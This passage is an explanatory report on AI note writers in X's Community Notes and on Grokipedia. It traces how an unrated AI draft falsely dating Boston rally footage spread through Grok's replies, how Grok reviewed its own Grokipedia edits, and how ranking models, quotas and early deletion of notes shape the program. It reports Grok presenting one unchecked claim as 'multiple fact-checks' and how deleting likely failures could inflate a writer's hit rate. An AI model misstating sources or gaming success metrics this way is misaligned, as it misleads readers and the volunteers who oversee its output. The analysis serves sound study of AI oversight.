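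Grok's own explanation was of this kind. Cole quotes an AI-generated account in which Grok misdated the clip "shortly after the broadcast" because of "superficial similarities to archived footage." A column from NBC10 Boston, quoted in Colorado Pols' *Elon Musk's AI Feeds False No Kings Day Denial* (2025), also uses the phrase "superficial similarities." The shared wording suggests that both versions came from Grok, in which case they count as one source. That source is also weak, because a chatbot asked about an old mistake generally writes a plausible story and has no record of its earlier reasoning.

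If Grok did misdate the clip before the note existed, the AI note writer could have taken the claim from Grok's replies or from users who repeated them. The two programs could also have made the same error independently. Notes and public replies on X both have timestamps, so a researcher with the full set of replies could establish which came first.

Cruz's source is uncertain too. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) identified the AI note writer as an account named Zesty Walnut Grackle and said the senator based his post on screenshots of its note. But Cruz's office hadn't answered PolitiFact's questions by the time PolitiFact published, and he could equally have relied on Grok or on other people's posts.

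### How a draft becomes evidence

When a chatbot answers a question about current events, search software usually finds passages that look relevant and adds them to the prompt, the text the model reads before replying. The model then writes an answer from those passages and what it learned in training.

An AI system can lose a note's status in the first step, when it fetches the data. X publishes the text of notes in one file and their status history in another, so a program that fetches only the text has no record of whether raters approved a note. The model then can't distinguish a note with Helpful status from a draft that nobody has rated. This matters because most proposed notes never gain approval.

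Grok may instead have found the draft through posts on X, which it can search. Users were posting screenshots of the draft and repeating its claim. If Grok picked up the claim from those posts, a rule that kept unapproved notes out of its search results wouldn't have prevented that.

People also ignored the note's status, even when they could see it. The screenshot in the ThePatriotOasis post included the words "Not shown on X. Needs ratings." Downing nevertheless told her viewers that "Community notes researchers ran some reverse image searches" and matched the clip to 2017. She was attributing a machine-written draft to human investigators, and the searches that BBC Verify ran showed the opposite. Her version also included details missing from the note, such as the name of the 2017 program on which MSNBC had supposedly first shown the footage. People who used the note to argue that the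 turnout was fake paid less attention to its concession that the rally was "indeed a large event."

Other chatbots similarly misjudge the standing of a source. When Full Fact tested several of them on false stories about British public figures, one of Google's Gemini models supported a false claim about King Charles III with links to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact regularly debunks.

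Once Grok had repeated the draft, a reader who saw both could count the same claim twice. For example, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the clip is old, and that any checker who investigates is right 80% of the time. One checker who says "old" should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. A second who reaches the same answer independently should raise it to 80%. But if the second checker only copied the first, the estimate should stay at 50%. If Grok copied notes half the time and otherwise checked for itself, its agreement should raise the estimate to about 60%.

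A reader can't make this correction without knowing where Grok got its answer. Grok made the problem worse by citing "multiple fact-checks", which implied that several independent people had already checked the claim.

### Why the rating stage didn't prevent the harm

Raters never gave the note Helpful status, so it never appeared to the public under the post. The bridging algorithm worked as intended, but it controls only whether the public sees a note under a post. This note reached readers through screenshots and Grok's replies.

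Contributors have to see drafts to rate them, and anyone who can see a draft can take a screenshot of it, as was true when people wrote all the notes. Sofia Rubinson, an editor at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, told CJR that this was the first case she could remember in which a false claim spread from a note that hadn't been fully rated. Grok's public replies were a newer way for the claim to reach people who had no access to drafts, and they didn't include the warning visible in the screenshots.

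The note's status was also uninformative while the claim was spreading, because Needs More Ratings doesn't mean a note is false. An AI that excluded only notes with Not Helpful status would still have used this one. The ThePatriotOasis post appeared less than 23 hours after the broadcast. Successful notes take longer than that on average, so even a correct note would probably have come too late to stop the accusation from spreading widely.

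Contributors had supplied correct information early. The note with links to same-day video existed about 12 hours before the ThePatriotOasis post, and at least one rater later marked it helpful, clear and well sourced. If Grok was reading proposed notes regardless of status, it had access to evidence on both sides.

Copeland and colleagues report that Grok changed its answer and began citing BBC Verify after a BBC Verify journalist posted on X. Grok probably picked up the error because it draws on recent posts and notes, and it picked up the correction the same way. Cole writes that Grok retracted the claim within hours, but That's Nonsense reports a delay of two days. Both may be right, because Grok writes each reply separately and can give one user the corrected answer while another still gets the old one.

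Zesty Walnut Grackle eventually acknowledged its mistake too and posted a screenshot of its incorrect note. Neither correction removed the copies already circulating. By Monday morning, people had shared Downing's video more than 700 times, and she hadn't retracted it.

### Circular sourcing on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has had a slower version of this problem for years. Someone adds a false statement to an article, a journalist copies it, and an editor cites the journalist's work as proof. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named the process "citogenesis" in 2011. In one case, an American student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia page. British newspapers later used the name, and Wikipedia cited one of them.

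As with the Boston note, an unsupported statement lost the evidence of its origin when someone copied it, and the copy later looked like independent confirmation. Wikipedia has two defenses. Under its rules, editors should not cite Wikipedia or sources that rely on it, and its public edit history shows the time of every change. Anyone suspicious of a citation can check whether the statement was on Wikipedia before the cited article came out. This lets people prove circular sourcing after it happens, though it doesn't prevent it.

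### Grokipedia as its own editor and source

Nine days after the Boston rally, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, with roughly 885,000 articles. Much of its content came from Wikipedia. In *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) traced nearly every entry to a Wikipedia page with the same title. They found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references, or pages where Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing one another's changes.

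Wikipedia readers can open a page's edit history and discussion page to see whether editors disagree about a passage, but Grokipedia's rewrite presents only a finished text. Hadad and colleagues found that the underlying narratives remained much the same, so the main loss was the visible record of dispute and revision.

Grokipedia also shortened the loop that Munroe had described. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compared nearly all of Grokipedia with the English Wikipedia, found entries that cited the Grok chatbot's own output. The paper's term for this is "LLM auto-citogenesis" (LLM stands for large language model). A claim can come back as a source without a journalist's mistake because one company's model produces both the claim and the article that cites it.

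Readers can suggest changes to a Grokipedia entry. In November 2025, PolitiFact reported that it was unclear whether a person or Grok corrected errors. Later accounts agree that Grok made the decisions. Hadad and colleagues describe a language model that acts as a central reviewer, accepting or rejecting each proposal and writing an explanation. A Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions told Savage (2026), in *Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, that people propose changes, cite sources and try to persuade the AI.

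Grok soon became the main source of suggestions too. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok was submitting more than three-quarters of the suggestions. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

Those acceptance rates show that Grok rejected some of its own proposals, but not that its review could catch its own factual errors. In one example from CJR, Grok suggested adding a political dispute to the page on Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and then rejected it as too minor, which is a judgment about relevance. In another, it proposed stating that Elon Musk had never been mentioned in the Jeffrey Epstein files, one day after the release of a batch that mentioned him several times. A reviewer running on the same model may well have the same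 gap in knowledge that produced such a suggestion. Community Notes at least has people with differing views judge AI-written notes.

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined a larger set of 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. Two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor," filed 57.8% of them. That share is lower than the Tow Center's, probably because this set covers a longer period, including months when the automated accounts were inactive. Thirteen people made 42.6% of the human suggestions.

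The system then stopped in stages. The automated accounts stopped submitting edits between March and mid-April 2026, and decisions on suggestions ended around April 25. People kept sending about 216 corrections a week, and 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision by the time DiResta and Robertson published their analysis in August. Grokipedia had not been corrected to show, for example, that SpaceX went public in June. Spam was an unlikely cause of the halt, since 97% of submissions were factual updates and Grok had been approving or implementing about three-quarters of those beforehand.

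The edit log had become unreliable even earlier. Each suggestion was tied to a particular passage, and a mass rewrite around March 14 appears to have broken those ties. Many accepted edits then appeared in the log as rejected. On the page for the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten approved edits were later marked as rejected, although the article seemed to include their contents. PPC Land, a marketing news site covering the analysis, also reported 8,658 edits that Grok had approved but never applied. An AI or a researcher reading the log could therefore mistake accepted edits for rejected ones, or assume that approved edits had been applied when they had not.

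*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) reports that updates resumed in late September. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about his career. A separate article merged him with a baseball player of the same name. Both articles were labeled "fact-checked by Grok." He judged that only seven of the 32 errors were details Grok had made up. He also thought Grok was good at finding obscure information, and that Wikipedia's editors could learn from this.

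Grokipedia's errors can reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in other AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. While Grokipedia's review system was down, a person who found a false statement about themselves in one of those answers had no working way to get it corrected at the source.

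## How questions to an AI choose what the crowd checks

When users publicly ask Grok whether a post is true, their questions help determine which posts the crowd spends its time on, whatever Grok answers. This is the second link of the feedback loop.

### Four lists of posts

People can write a note on any post, but AI note writers work from lists that X supplies. Miller and colleagues describe four, as they stood in June 2026:

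| List | What puts a post on it | Posts per day | Median age of post on arrival | Human successes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several note requests (highest demand) | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several note requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One note request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One implicit signal, no request | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

The last column takes all posts on which a human-written note reached Helpful status and gives the share that appeared on each list.

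Note requests are explicit, while implicit signals are ones X infers from other behavior, such as a reply that reads "@grok is this true?" One implicit signal can put a post on the largest list, and the post moves to smaller lists as requests accumulate. This route is fairly new. *World's First AI Community Note*, by nathanpmyoung, who developed the first AI note writer, reports that when the writer started work in September 2025, posts reached it only through explicit requests.

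The largest list holds nearly four times as many posts as the XL list but covers only 3.1 points more of the human successes. Its main advantage is speed. The typical post arrives almost six hours sooner, and a tenth arrive within nine minutes of publication. The coverage figure counts only posts on which people had already succeeded, so subjects that human writers ignore can't lower it.

X gives more weight to signals and writers with a record of success. Each requester has a "helpfulness score" based on the results of their earlier requests. When the button launched, Social Media Today reported that users could make five requests a day, and that X might raise the limit if requests led to more helpful notes. AI note writers have to earn access to the bigger lists. The largest is open only to those whose Helpful notes outnumbered their Not Helpful ones by at least 100 in the past 90 days.

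A question to Grok therefore reaches mainly one AI note writer, X's own Community Writer. The others wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the two smallest lists. Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer had notes rated Helpful on 946 posts from the largest list and 206 from the smallest. Some of those 946 posts would probably have reached a smaller list later, and X hasn't published how many of them began with a question to Grok.

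### Whether a question to Grok is a useful signal

Tens of thousands of people ask Grok to check something every day, and *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) argues that many such questions under a post are a good sign of viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. The best evidence on this comes from before X connected the questions to note writing. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March 7 to May 28, 2025, and matched the 69,157 posts they concerned to Community Notes data. Of those posts, 11.2% had at least one note request and 4.9% received a proposed note.

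The number of Grok prompts under a post was not significantly linked to whether anyone requested a note (p = 0.098) or whether a note reached Helpful status (p = 0.668). The estimates were also small, as a one-standard-deviation increase in prompts was associated with about 3% higher odds of a request and slightly lower odds of a Helpful note. But the analysis may understate the link because it held the number of replies constant, and about 80% of prompts were themselves replies. If the prompt counts came only from the sampled exchanges, they would also be too low for many posts.

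The content of people's questions mattered more than how often they asked. People asked the AI to verify something in only 17.8% of prompts. In others, they asked for jokes, images or background information. With other features of the post held constant, verification questions were associated with 2.6 times the odds of a note request and 3.7 times the odds of a Helpful note. This association could exist even if the questions didn't cause the notes, because people presumably ask "is this true?" about doubtful posts, which also attract notes.

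On 85.7% of posts that eventually got a Helpful note, someone had prompted Grok before the note became visible. Half of all verification questions came within about six hours of the post, while the first Helpful note took a median of 21 hours.

When these data were collected, X had no built-in way to pass users' questions to Grok on to note writers. It opened its program for AI note writers more than three months after the data end. Finding no link between the number of prompts and later notes in spring 2025 therefore doesn't rule one out now. Bobek and colleagues suggested that platforms use such prompts as a signal of what needs checking, and X has since done so.

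They also expected prompts to widen the range of posts that get scrutiny, and some evidence supports this. In *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media*, Pilarski and Pröllochs (2026) compared 558,190 note requests with the same number of notes. Posts with requests averaged 4.8 million views, compared with 2.2 million for posts with notes, and 75.6% of requests concerned posts in English, compared with 56.5% of notes. More than half of the Grok prompts in the 2025 sample were in languages other than English. Questions to Grok could therefore bring in posts that the request button misses, if those posts pass the next stage.

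### The Notable Post Model

Even among posts that people asked Grok to verify in 2025, only 2.2% got a Helpful note. An AI that wrote about every post on the largest list would waste most of its effort and a lot of raters' time. The Community Writer therefore filters posts with the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that estimates how likely a post is to get a Helpful note.

The model uses a post's text, language, age and engagement, and whether it includes an image or video. It also uses information about the author, including follower count and the outcomes of earlier notes on their posts. An account whose posts have often received Helpful notes can therefore look more promising than one that nobody has checked.

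The model that chooses the Community Writer's next posts is trained on past posts from the four lists. A post counts as a success if any writer, human or AI, earned a Helpful note on it, and as a failure otherwise. The Community Writer's own notes therefore help determine which posts count as successes. AI notes account for a large part of these successes. In June 2026, 42% of all posts with Helpful notes had no human-written proposal.

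These labels depend on both whether anyone wrote a note and whether raters approved it. Suppose there are 100 misleading posts about vaccines and 100 about banking, and raters would approve one note in five on either subject. If writers add notes to 80 of the vaccine posts and 20 of the banking posts, the training data will contain 16 approved notes on vaccines and four on banking. A model trained on this data would learn that banking posts are a quarter as likely to get an approved note, although raters approve notes on both subjects at the same rate.

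The filter gets stricter as the lists get larger and the signal weaker. It is off for the smallest list and passes 86.4% of posts on the Large list, 54.4% on the XL list, and 17.1% on the largest. On the largest list, it cut 682,889 posts to 116,649 over the four weeks, and coverage of posts with human-written Helpful notes fell from 73.4% to 55.8%. The filter discarded 83% of the list's posts but only 24% of those with human-written Helpful notes, far fewer than it would have lost by discarding posts at random. Many of the rejected posts probably had too few viewers to attract the ten or so ratings that a Helpful note needs.

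A rejection isn't necessarily final. The model scores some very new posts again after 45 minutes, and a post that gets enough requests can reach the smallest list, where the filter doesn't apply. When Miller and colleagues tested the model's accuracy, they left out the Community Writer's own notes so that the model couldn't score well merely by predicting them, but they kept those notes in the training data. The test can't detect mistakes on posts that nobody else wrote about, because wrongly rejecting such a post looks the same as correctly rejecting it.

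### An urn with two subjects

Police forces have had a similar problem with software that predicts crime. The software sends officers where earlier patrols found crime, but officers can find crime only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn containing balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. Each day, the color of a randomly drawn ball determines where the officer goes. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same color if the officer finds a crime.

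If the two neighborhoods have equal crime rates, the split of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck, and no one can tell from the data that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the neighborhood with the 11% rate eventually gets all the patrols.

In Community Notes, subjects correspond to the neighborhoods, notes to the patrols, and Helpful notes to the discovered crimes. Suppose that science and politics have equal numbers of misleading posts, and that raters approve 20% of notes on science and 14% of notes on politics. These rates are close to real ones. *Effects of Request Alerts on the Diversity and Visibility of Community Notes* (Gong and Wu, 2026) found rates of 20.6% for science and technology and 13.5% for politics and conflict among experienced writers who were not responding to requests.

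An AI writes 800 notes per round, starting with 400 each on science and politics. In the first round, 80 of the science notes and 56 of the politics notes earn a Helpful rating. The AI divides its next 800 notes in the same proportion, so politics gets 41% of them. For simplicity, the urn holds only the latest round's results, as if developers retrained the model on recent data alone. In the last column, people also write 100 notes on each subject every round, whatever the AI does, and the AI learns from those too.

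| Round | Politics' share of AI notes, AI data only | Politics' share of AI notes, with human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 14% | 24% |
| 10 | 3% | 20% |
| Long run | 0% | 19% |

Notes on politics do succeed less often, but the AI mistakenly applies that difference again in every round. By the tenth round it writes about 22 notes on politics and three are rated Helpful, which seems to confirm that the subject isn't worth covering. In an urn that kept all its old balls, the mix would shift the same way but more slowly. By the time science had ten times its original number of balls, politics would have five times its own.

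Human notes prevent the collapse but don't remove the bias. This matches what Ensign and colleagues found when they added crimes reported by residents, which enter the data regardless of where the police patrol. If people wrote half as many notes, politics' long-run share would fall from 19% to 12%.

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes discovered in heavily patrolled areas, so that extra patrols don't inflate the record. The equivalent for notes is to count Helpful notes per note written instead of the total. Politics would then stay at 41%. This corrects the estimate of how often notes succeed, but it still allocates attention by how often they succeed rather than by how much harm the false posts do. It also can't produce an estimate for a subject nobody writes notes about.

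The Community Writer is less vulnerable than this urn in some ways, because its model assesses each post on many features, people choose their own subjects, and heavily requested posts bypass the filter. But it could be more vulnerable in another way, because a cutoff can exclude a whole class of posts once their predicted chance of success falls even slightly below it, while the urn reduces attention gradually.

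### Evidence of concentration on X

The most direct test would be to send the Community Writer a random sample of the posts its filter rejects and count how many earn Helpful notes on each subject. If rejected posts about politics succeeded more often than the model predicted, and the gap grew with each retraining, the filter would be keeping out political posts that raters could have handled. Pass rates by subject over time would be weaker evidence, because a subject's share might fall for good reasons. Neither measurement appears to have been published. Miller and colleagues give pass rates by list but not by subject, although X has released the code that trains the model.

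The closest evidence is from human note writers on X, which shows top writers an alert for 24 hours when a post gathers enough requests for a note. Until late June 2025, this took five requests or one per 25,000 views, whichever was greater. Gong and Wu compared 10,432 notes that 318 top writers wrote under such alerts with 44,442 that the same writers wrote without them. Individual writers moved further from their recent subjects when they responded to alerts, but their combined notes became less varied because so many of them moved to the same subjects. Politics and conflict accounted for 46.6% of the notes with alerts and 38.3% of those without.

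This concentration runs in the opposite direction to the urn. Requests pull writers toward politics, where notes succeed less often, while a filter trained on success would push an AI away from politics. The two effects could partly cancel out in the Community Writer's lists, but nobody has measured which is stronger. A subject can also lose out for reasons other than its success rate. Notes on health succeeded about as often as notes on science, but only 9.3% of them came under an alert, compared with 22.2% for politics.

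Notes under alerts also succeeded more often. After accounting for differences between writers and topics, Gong and Wu estimated the gain at 8.4 percentage points for politics and 20.2 for science and technology. Writers may work harder when they know others want a note, or the requested posts may simply be easier to debunk. The data can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, requests are a better guide to where notes will succeed than to where they are most needed.

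Alerts change what people write about, though not by much overall. Only top writers see them, so Pilarski and Pröllochs compared top writers with other contributors on the same posts. They estimated that a visible request raised top writers' rate of note-writing by 32% on average. But requests often come too late to matter. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues found in *Request a Note* that the fifth request arrived a median of 13.4 hours after the post, while the first note arrived after 8.2 hours. Only about 12% of requested posts received a note that the requests had probably prompted. An AI that draws its posts from the lists depends on these signals far more than a person does.

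### Unselected posts and unresolved disputes

In October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, NewsGuard checked whether false election claims on X had Community Notes. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that 93.1% of the falsehoods had none. Thirteen of the posts carried a note, which implies a sample of about 190. X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four of the falsehoods and received no notes on them.

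A count of visible notes can't show why one is missing, so it isn't enough to blame the lists or the filter. Perhaps nobody selected the post, or perhaps several people wrote good notes and raters disagreed about them. More AI writing could help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

Disagreement was clearly the obstacle in one case from June 2026. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late ballot update. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* reports that writers proposed fifty notes to debunk the claim and that none reached the public. Both humans and AI programs had chosen to check the claim, and news organizations had published the evidence, but raters still couldn't agree.

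Chuai and colleagues examined 98,685 English-language posts that had each received at least five requests for a note, and 46.4% of them had no proposed note. Political posts had 28.4% lower odds of receiving a proposed note than other requested posts. Some of the posts without notes may have been accurate or only opinion, so a missing note was not necessarily a failure. Still, this is a different problem from the one in Los Angeles, because here nobody had proposed a note after users asked for one.

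A writer can also select a post but fail to find the evidence. DiResta, who studies election rumors, built an AI note writer that watches for requests about US elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she explains that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials may also answer a rumor on Facebook or X, where a person can read the reply but her program can't. It then has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere. Fast-moving events are also hard because someone has to investigate before there is anything to cite. ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, examined a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

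Researchers can tell most of these cases apart using X's public data. If a post has no proposed notes, writers either passed over it or found nothing to cite. If its notes are still pending, the number of ratings shows whether raters neglected them or disagreed about them. NewsGuard's sample would be much more informative if researchers sorted its posts this way.

In the Notable Post Model's labels, a post with fifty notes and no agreement counts as a failure, just like a post that nobody touched or one that needed no correction. If the Los Angeles posts were on the lists, they trained the model to predict that similar posts won't earn Helpful notes. Avoiding such posts saves raters' time, since another fifty notes would probably have achieved nothing. But raters might be able to agree on the next false claim about a vote count, and the model would make them less likely to get the chance.

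## How AI writers came to produce half of the published notes

AI programs wrote 93 Community Notes in September 2025, the month X first admitted them, and 8,109 in February 2026. These counts come from *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank. In early November 2025, CJR attributed about a tenth of the program's notes to eight AI accounts. Zesty Walnut Grackle, the account behind the false note on the Boston footage, was by then the platform's most prolific contributor, with 1,143 notes since September 1, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own Community Writer alone produced 52%.

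### From post to proposed note

Miller and colleagues froze the Community Writer's code and models for four weeks from June 2, 2026, to describe and measure a stable system. After the Notable Post Model selects a post, two language models research it. Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model, works from a long prompt about what makes a good note. CN Grok is a version that X trained on data about which notes people found helpful, so its prompt is short. CN Grok also receives the sources that users most often suggested when they requested a note. Both models can search the web and X and examine images, and either can decline to write a note if the post isn't misleading or there is too little evidence.

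Each model drafts up to three notes. A small classifier named ClaimOpinion, which predicts whether people will think a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion, picks the best draft from each model. Those drafts then have to pass up to three filters:

- **The Helpfulness Rejector**, another customized Grok, predicts whether raters will find the note helpful. It is more lenient when more users have asked for a note.
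- **The Recent Context Rejector** compares the draft with the Community Writer's 100 latest Helpful notes and 100 latest failures, and blocks drafts that repeat a specific mistake.
- **The Screenshot Rejector** compares images or video in the post with screenshots of the note's sources. If a note says that footage is old, a source must show the same footage.

The Boston note should have failed the last of these.

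If drafts from both models pass, the Community Writer submits CN Grok's. On a random 10% of posts, it may submit the other model's draft too. If its note hasn't reached Helpful status, it reconsiders the post after one hour and again after three. A fourth filter blocks revisions that add too little.

The program checks the note's ratings every 60 seconds. From the third rating onward, a Deletion Model estimates whether the note will succeed, using the number of ratings of each kind, the reasons raters ticked, and the raters' positions on the viewpoint scale. If the note seems unlikely to succeed, the Community Writer withdraws it. The confidence required for withdrawal is high after three or four ratings and lower after five.

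Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, but it replaces the crowd's verdict with a prediction of it. A note needs about ten ratings to succeed, so the prediction can never be proven wrong if the note is deleted after three. The deleted note also joins the list of failures that the Recent Context Rejector uses to judge new drafts, so a mistaken deletion can count as evidence against similar notes.

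The numbers below come from Miller and colleagues' four weeks of data, with totals added. They count posts, not drafts, and a post can appear in more than one row.

| Where the post came from | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note | Helpful, as share of submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small list | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 | 10.5% |
| Large list | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 | 7.9% |
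| XL list | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 | 9.6% |
| XXL list | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 | 10.5% |
| Second try on very new posts | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 | 5.2% |
| Revisions | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 | 5.7% |
| **Total** | **239,850** | **40,050** | **3,637** | **9.1%** |

The filters stop about five drafts in six before any volunteer sees them, and raters approve about one in eleven of the rest. The filters are strictest on the XXL list, where users have shown the least demand, so submitted notes succeed about as often there as on the Small list. Nearly 36,000 redrafts led to only 78 Helpful notes.

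### Admission and the quota

Anyone can apply to run an AI note writer, using an X account that isn't already a Community Notes contributor. The AI first writes practice notes, and X checks the latest 50. At least 95% must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. X also uses ClaimOpinion to compare the notes with past Helpful ones. At least 30% must score above the 20th percentile of those past notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th.

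None of these checks tests whether a note is true. A false note with working links and a neutral tone could pass all three.

Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active in June. Of the rest, 13 never finished 50 practice notes, five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and 15 passed but didn't publish anything.

After admission, the number of notes a program may submit depends on its hit rate:

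**hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)**

X calculates this rate over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses whichever is higher. The 14-day version leaves out pending notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalized for choosing posts that few people see. The allowance rises much faster than the hit rate. The last column below shows the product of the two, assuming every note counts toward the rate.

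| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful minus Not Helpful, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 8% | 36 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 12% | 110 | 13 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 or more |

The first row is roughly the average human record, in which 10.4% of notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. An AI writer with the same record could propose only five notes a day. The quota therefore limits how many mediocre AI notes reach volunteers, and X cuts it further if a writer's latest verdicts are mostly Not Helpful.

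The rule also makes early success compound. Suppose two new writers are equally good, and each of their notes has a 10% chance of becoming Helpful and almost no chance of becoming Not Helpful. After 100 notes each, luck could easily leave one with 12 Helpful notes and the other with eight. The first may then submit 110 notes a day and the second 36.

Luck affects a writer's hit rate less as it writes more notes, but X also rewards totals. A writer with a surplus of 100 Helpful notes within 90 days gains access to the XXL list and can see ratings as they arrive. At those allowances, and with one note in ten succeeding, the first writer would reach that surplus in about nine days and the second in about 28. A writer with a steady hit rate of 5% would never qualify, because 15 notes a day would give it a surplus of only 68 in 90 days.

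Live ratings make it easier for a writer to keep a high hit rate. Suppose a writer has 15 Helpful notes, ten Not Helpful and 75 pending, for a hit rate of 5% and an allowance of 15 notes a day. If it had used live ratings to delete eight of the ten failed notes before they received Not Helpful status, those eight would still count toward its total number of notes but would not be subtracted from its Helpful notes. Its hit rate would be 13% and its allowance 140 notes a day, with no improvement in the writing. Writers without live access depend on public status data that X releases 48 hours late.

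One rule limits growth. A writer's daily allowance can't exceed five times its average daily output over the past 30 days, though this cap never falls below five notes. New writers get an allowance of ten notes a day until they have submitted 20.

### What the Community Writer adds

In June, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status. Its notes received 55% of all views of Helpful notes but 22% of all ratings. By these shares, it needed about a quarter as many ratings per Helpful note as everyone else combined. Deletion accounts for some of this, because a note withdrawn after a few votes receives no more ratings.

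Miller and colleagues present AI and human writers as complementary. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI, 30% only by people, and 28% by both. Their figures imply that the 28% is made up of 17% where an AI note reached Helpful status, sometimes alongside a human note, and 11% where only human notes did.

They interpret the AI-only posts as a sign that human contributors saw the AI note and saw no need to write an alternative. Some contributors may have made that choice, but others may never have seen the post or may have given up because a note was already there.

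They also report that AI writing is "additive", since the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between early September 2025 and late September 2026. But by September 2026 the Community Writer was producing 55% of Helpful notes. The remaining 45% equaled 84% of the earlier daily total (0.45 × 1.86), so other writers, human and AI together, were earning about 16% fewer Helpful notes a day than contributors had earned before AI writers arrived. Coverage therefore increased by less than the Community Writer's output. These totals don't show whether people wrote less or whether their notes succeeded less often.

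### Six accounts with one owner

Until autumn 2026, outsiders didn't know who ran the most productive AI accounts. In May, Indicator wrote that the program was coming under the control of "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers." X's paper and the release of the Community Writer's code showed that X was the main operator.

DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an article written with Alexios Mantzarlis for Indicator, calculated that in September six accounts run by X wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated Helpful, whether written by AI or people. DiResta and Mantzarlis argued that X had created Community Notes to hand decisions about misinformation to users and had since taken much of that power back.

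X needs several accounts to work at this volume. The Community Writer submitted notes on more than 1,400 posts a day in June, but a single writer is limited to 500 notes a day. Miller and colleagues instead say that X uses multiple accounts so it can try out new features and models while keeping a reliable version running.

DiResta and Mantzarlis acknowledge that better writing could explain X's lead, but they doubt that it explains all of it. Once they counted deleted notes, about 9% of the X accounts' notes succeeded, a rate similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some of the most prolific human writers. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, found that X's Community Writer had the highest success rate of any group. The two findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues left out notes with too few ratings for a verdict and compared the Community Writer with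 all other AI writers combined, including weak ones.

X's more obvious advantages are money and access. The Community Writer drafts notes on about 66 posts for every one that gets a Helpful note. Each post can require up to six drafts, and two of the filters each run five times on a draft. X runs this on its own models. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested an AI note writer built at MIT, and their budget for model use determined the size of the experiment. They published 1,614 notes in three months, slightly more than the Community Writer submits in a day.

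DiResta has a program that writes notes about elections, but still approves each one before submission. To let the program read posts on X, DiResta would have to pay for Grok or X's data service, both of which X's engineers get for free. X also forbids developers to use its content to train or fine-tune a large general-purpose model, which appears to prevent outsiders from building a version of CN Grok on the same material.

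The benefit of access to X is less certain than its cost. X is one of the most common sources in notes, because the correction to a post is often in another post. Li and Bakker found that human notes linking to X received better ratings than other human notes, but links to X made almost no difference to the ratings of their AI writer's notes.

X says that the Community Writer gets no special treatment. According to Miller and colleagues, it runs outside the company's internal systems, uses the same interface as other AI writers, and follows the same admission rules and quota. DiResta and Mantzarlis don't accuse X of breaking those rules, but X wrote them, and they reward scale.

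X's main defense is that human raters still decide which notes appear. When the program began in 2025, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, described it as "AI helping humans, with humans deciding," as quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Experts warn X's AI fact checkers could fuel misinformation*. He told Indicator in May 2026 that "people clearly value notes from AI writers," citing the growing number shown. Both statements came before the October analysis, but Miller and colleagues also argue that humans have the final say in the paper that revealed X's role.

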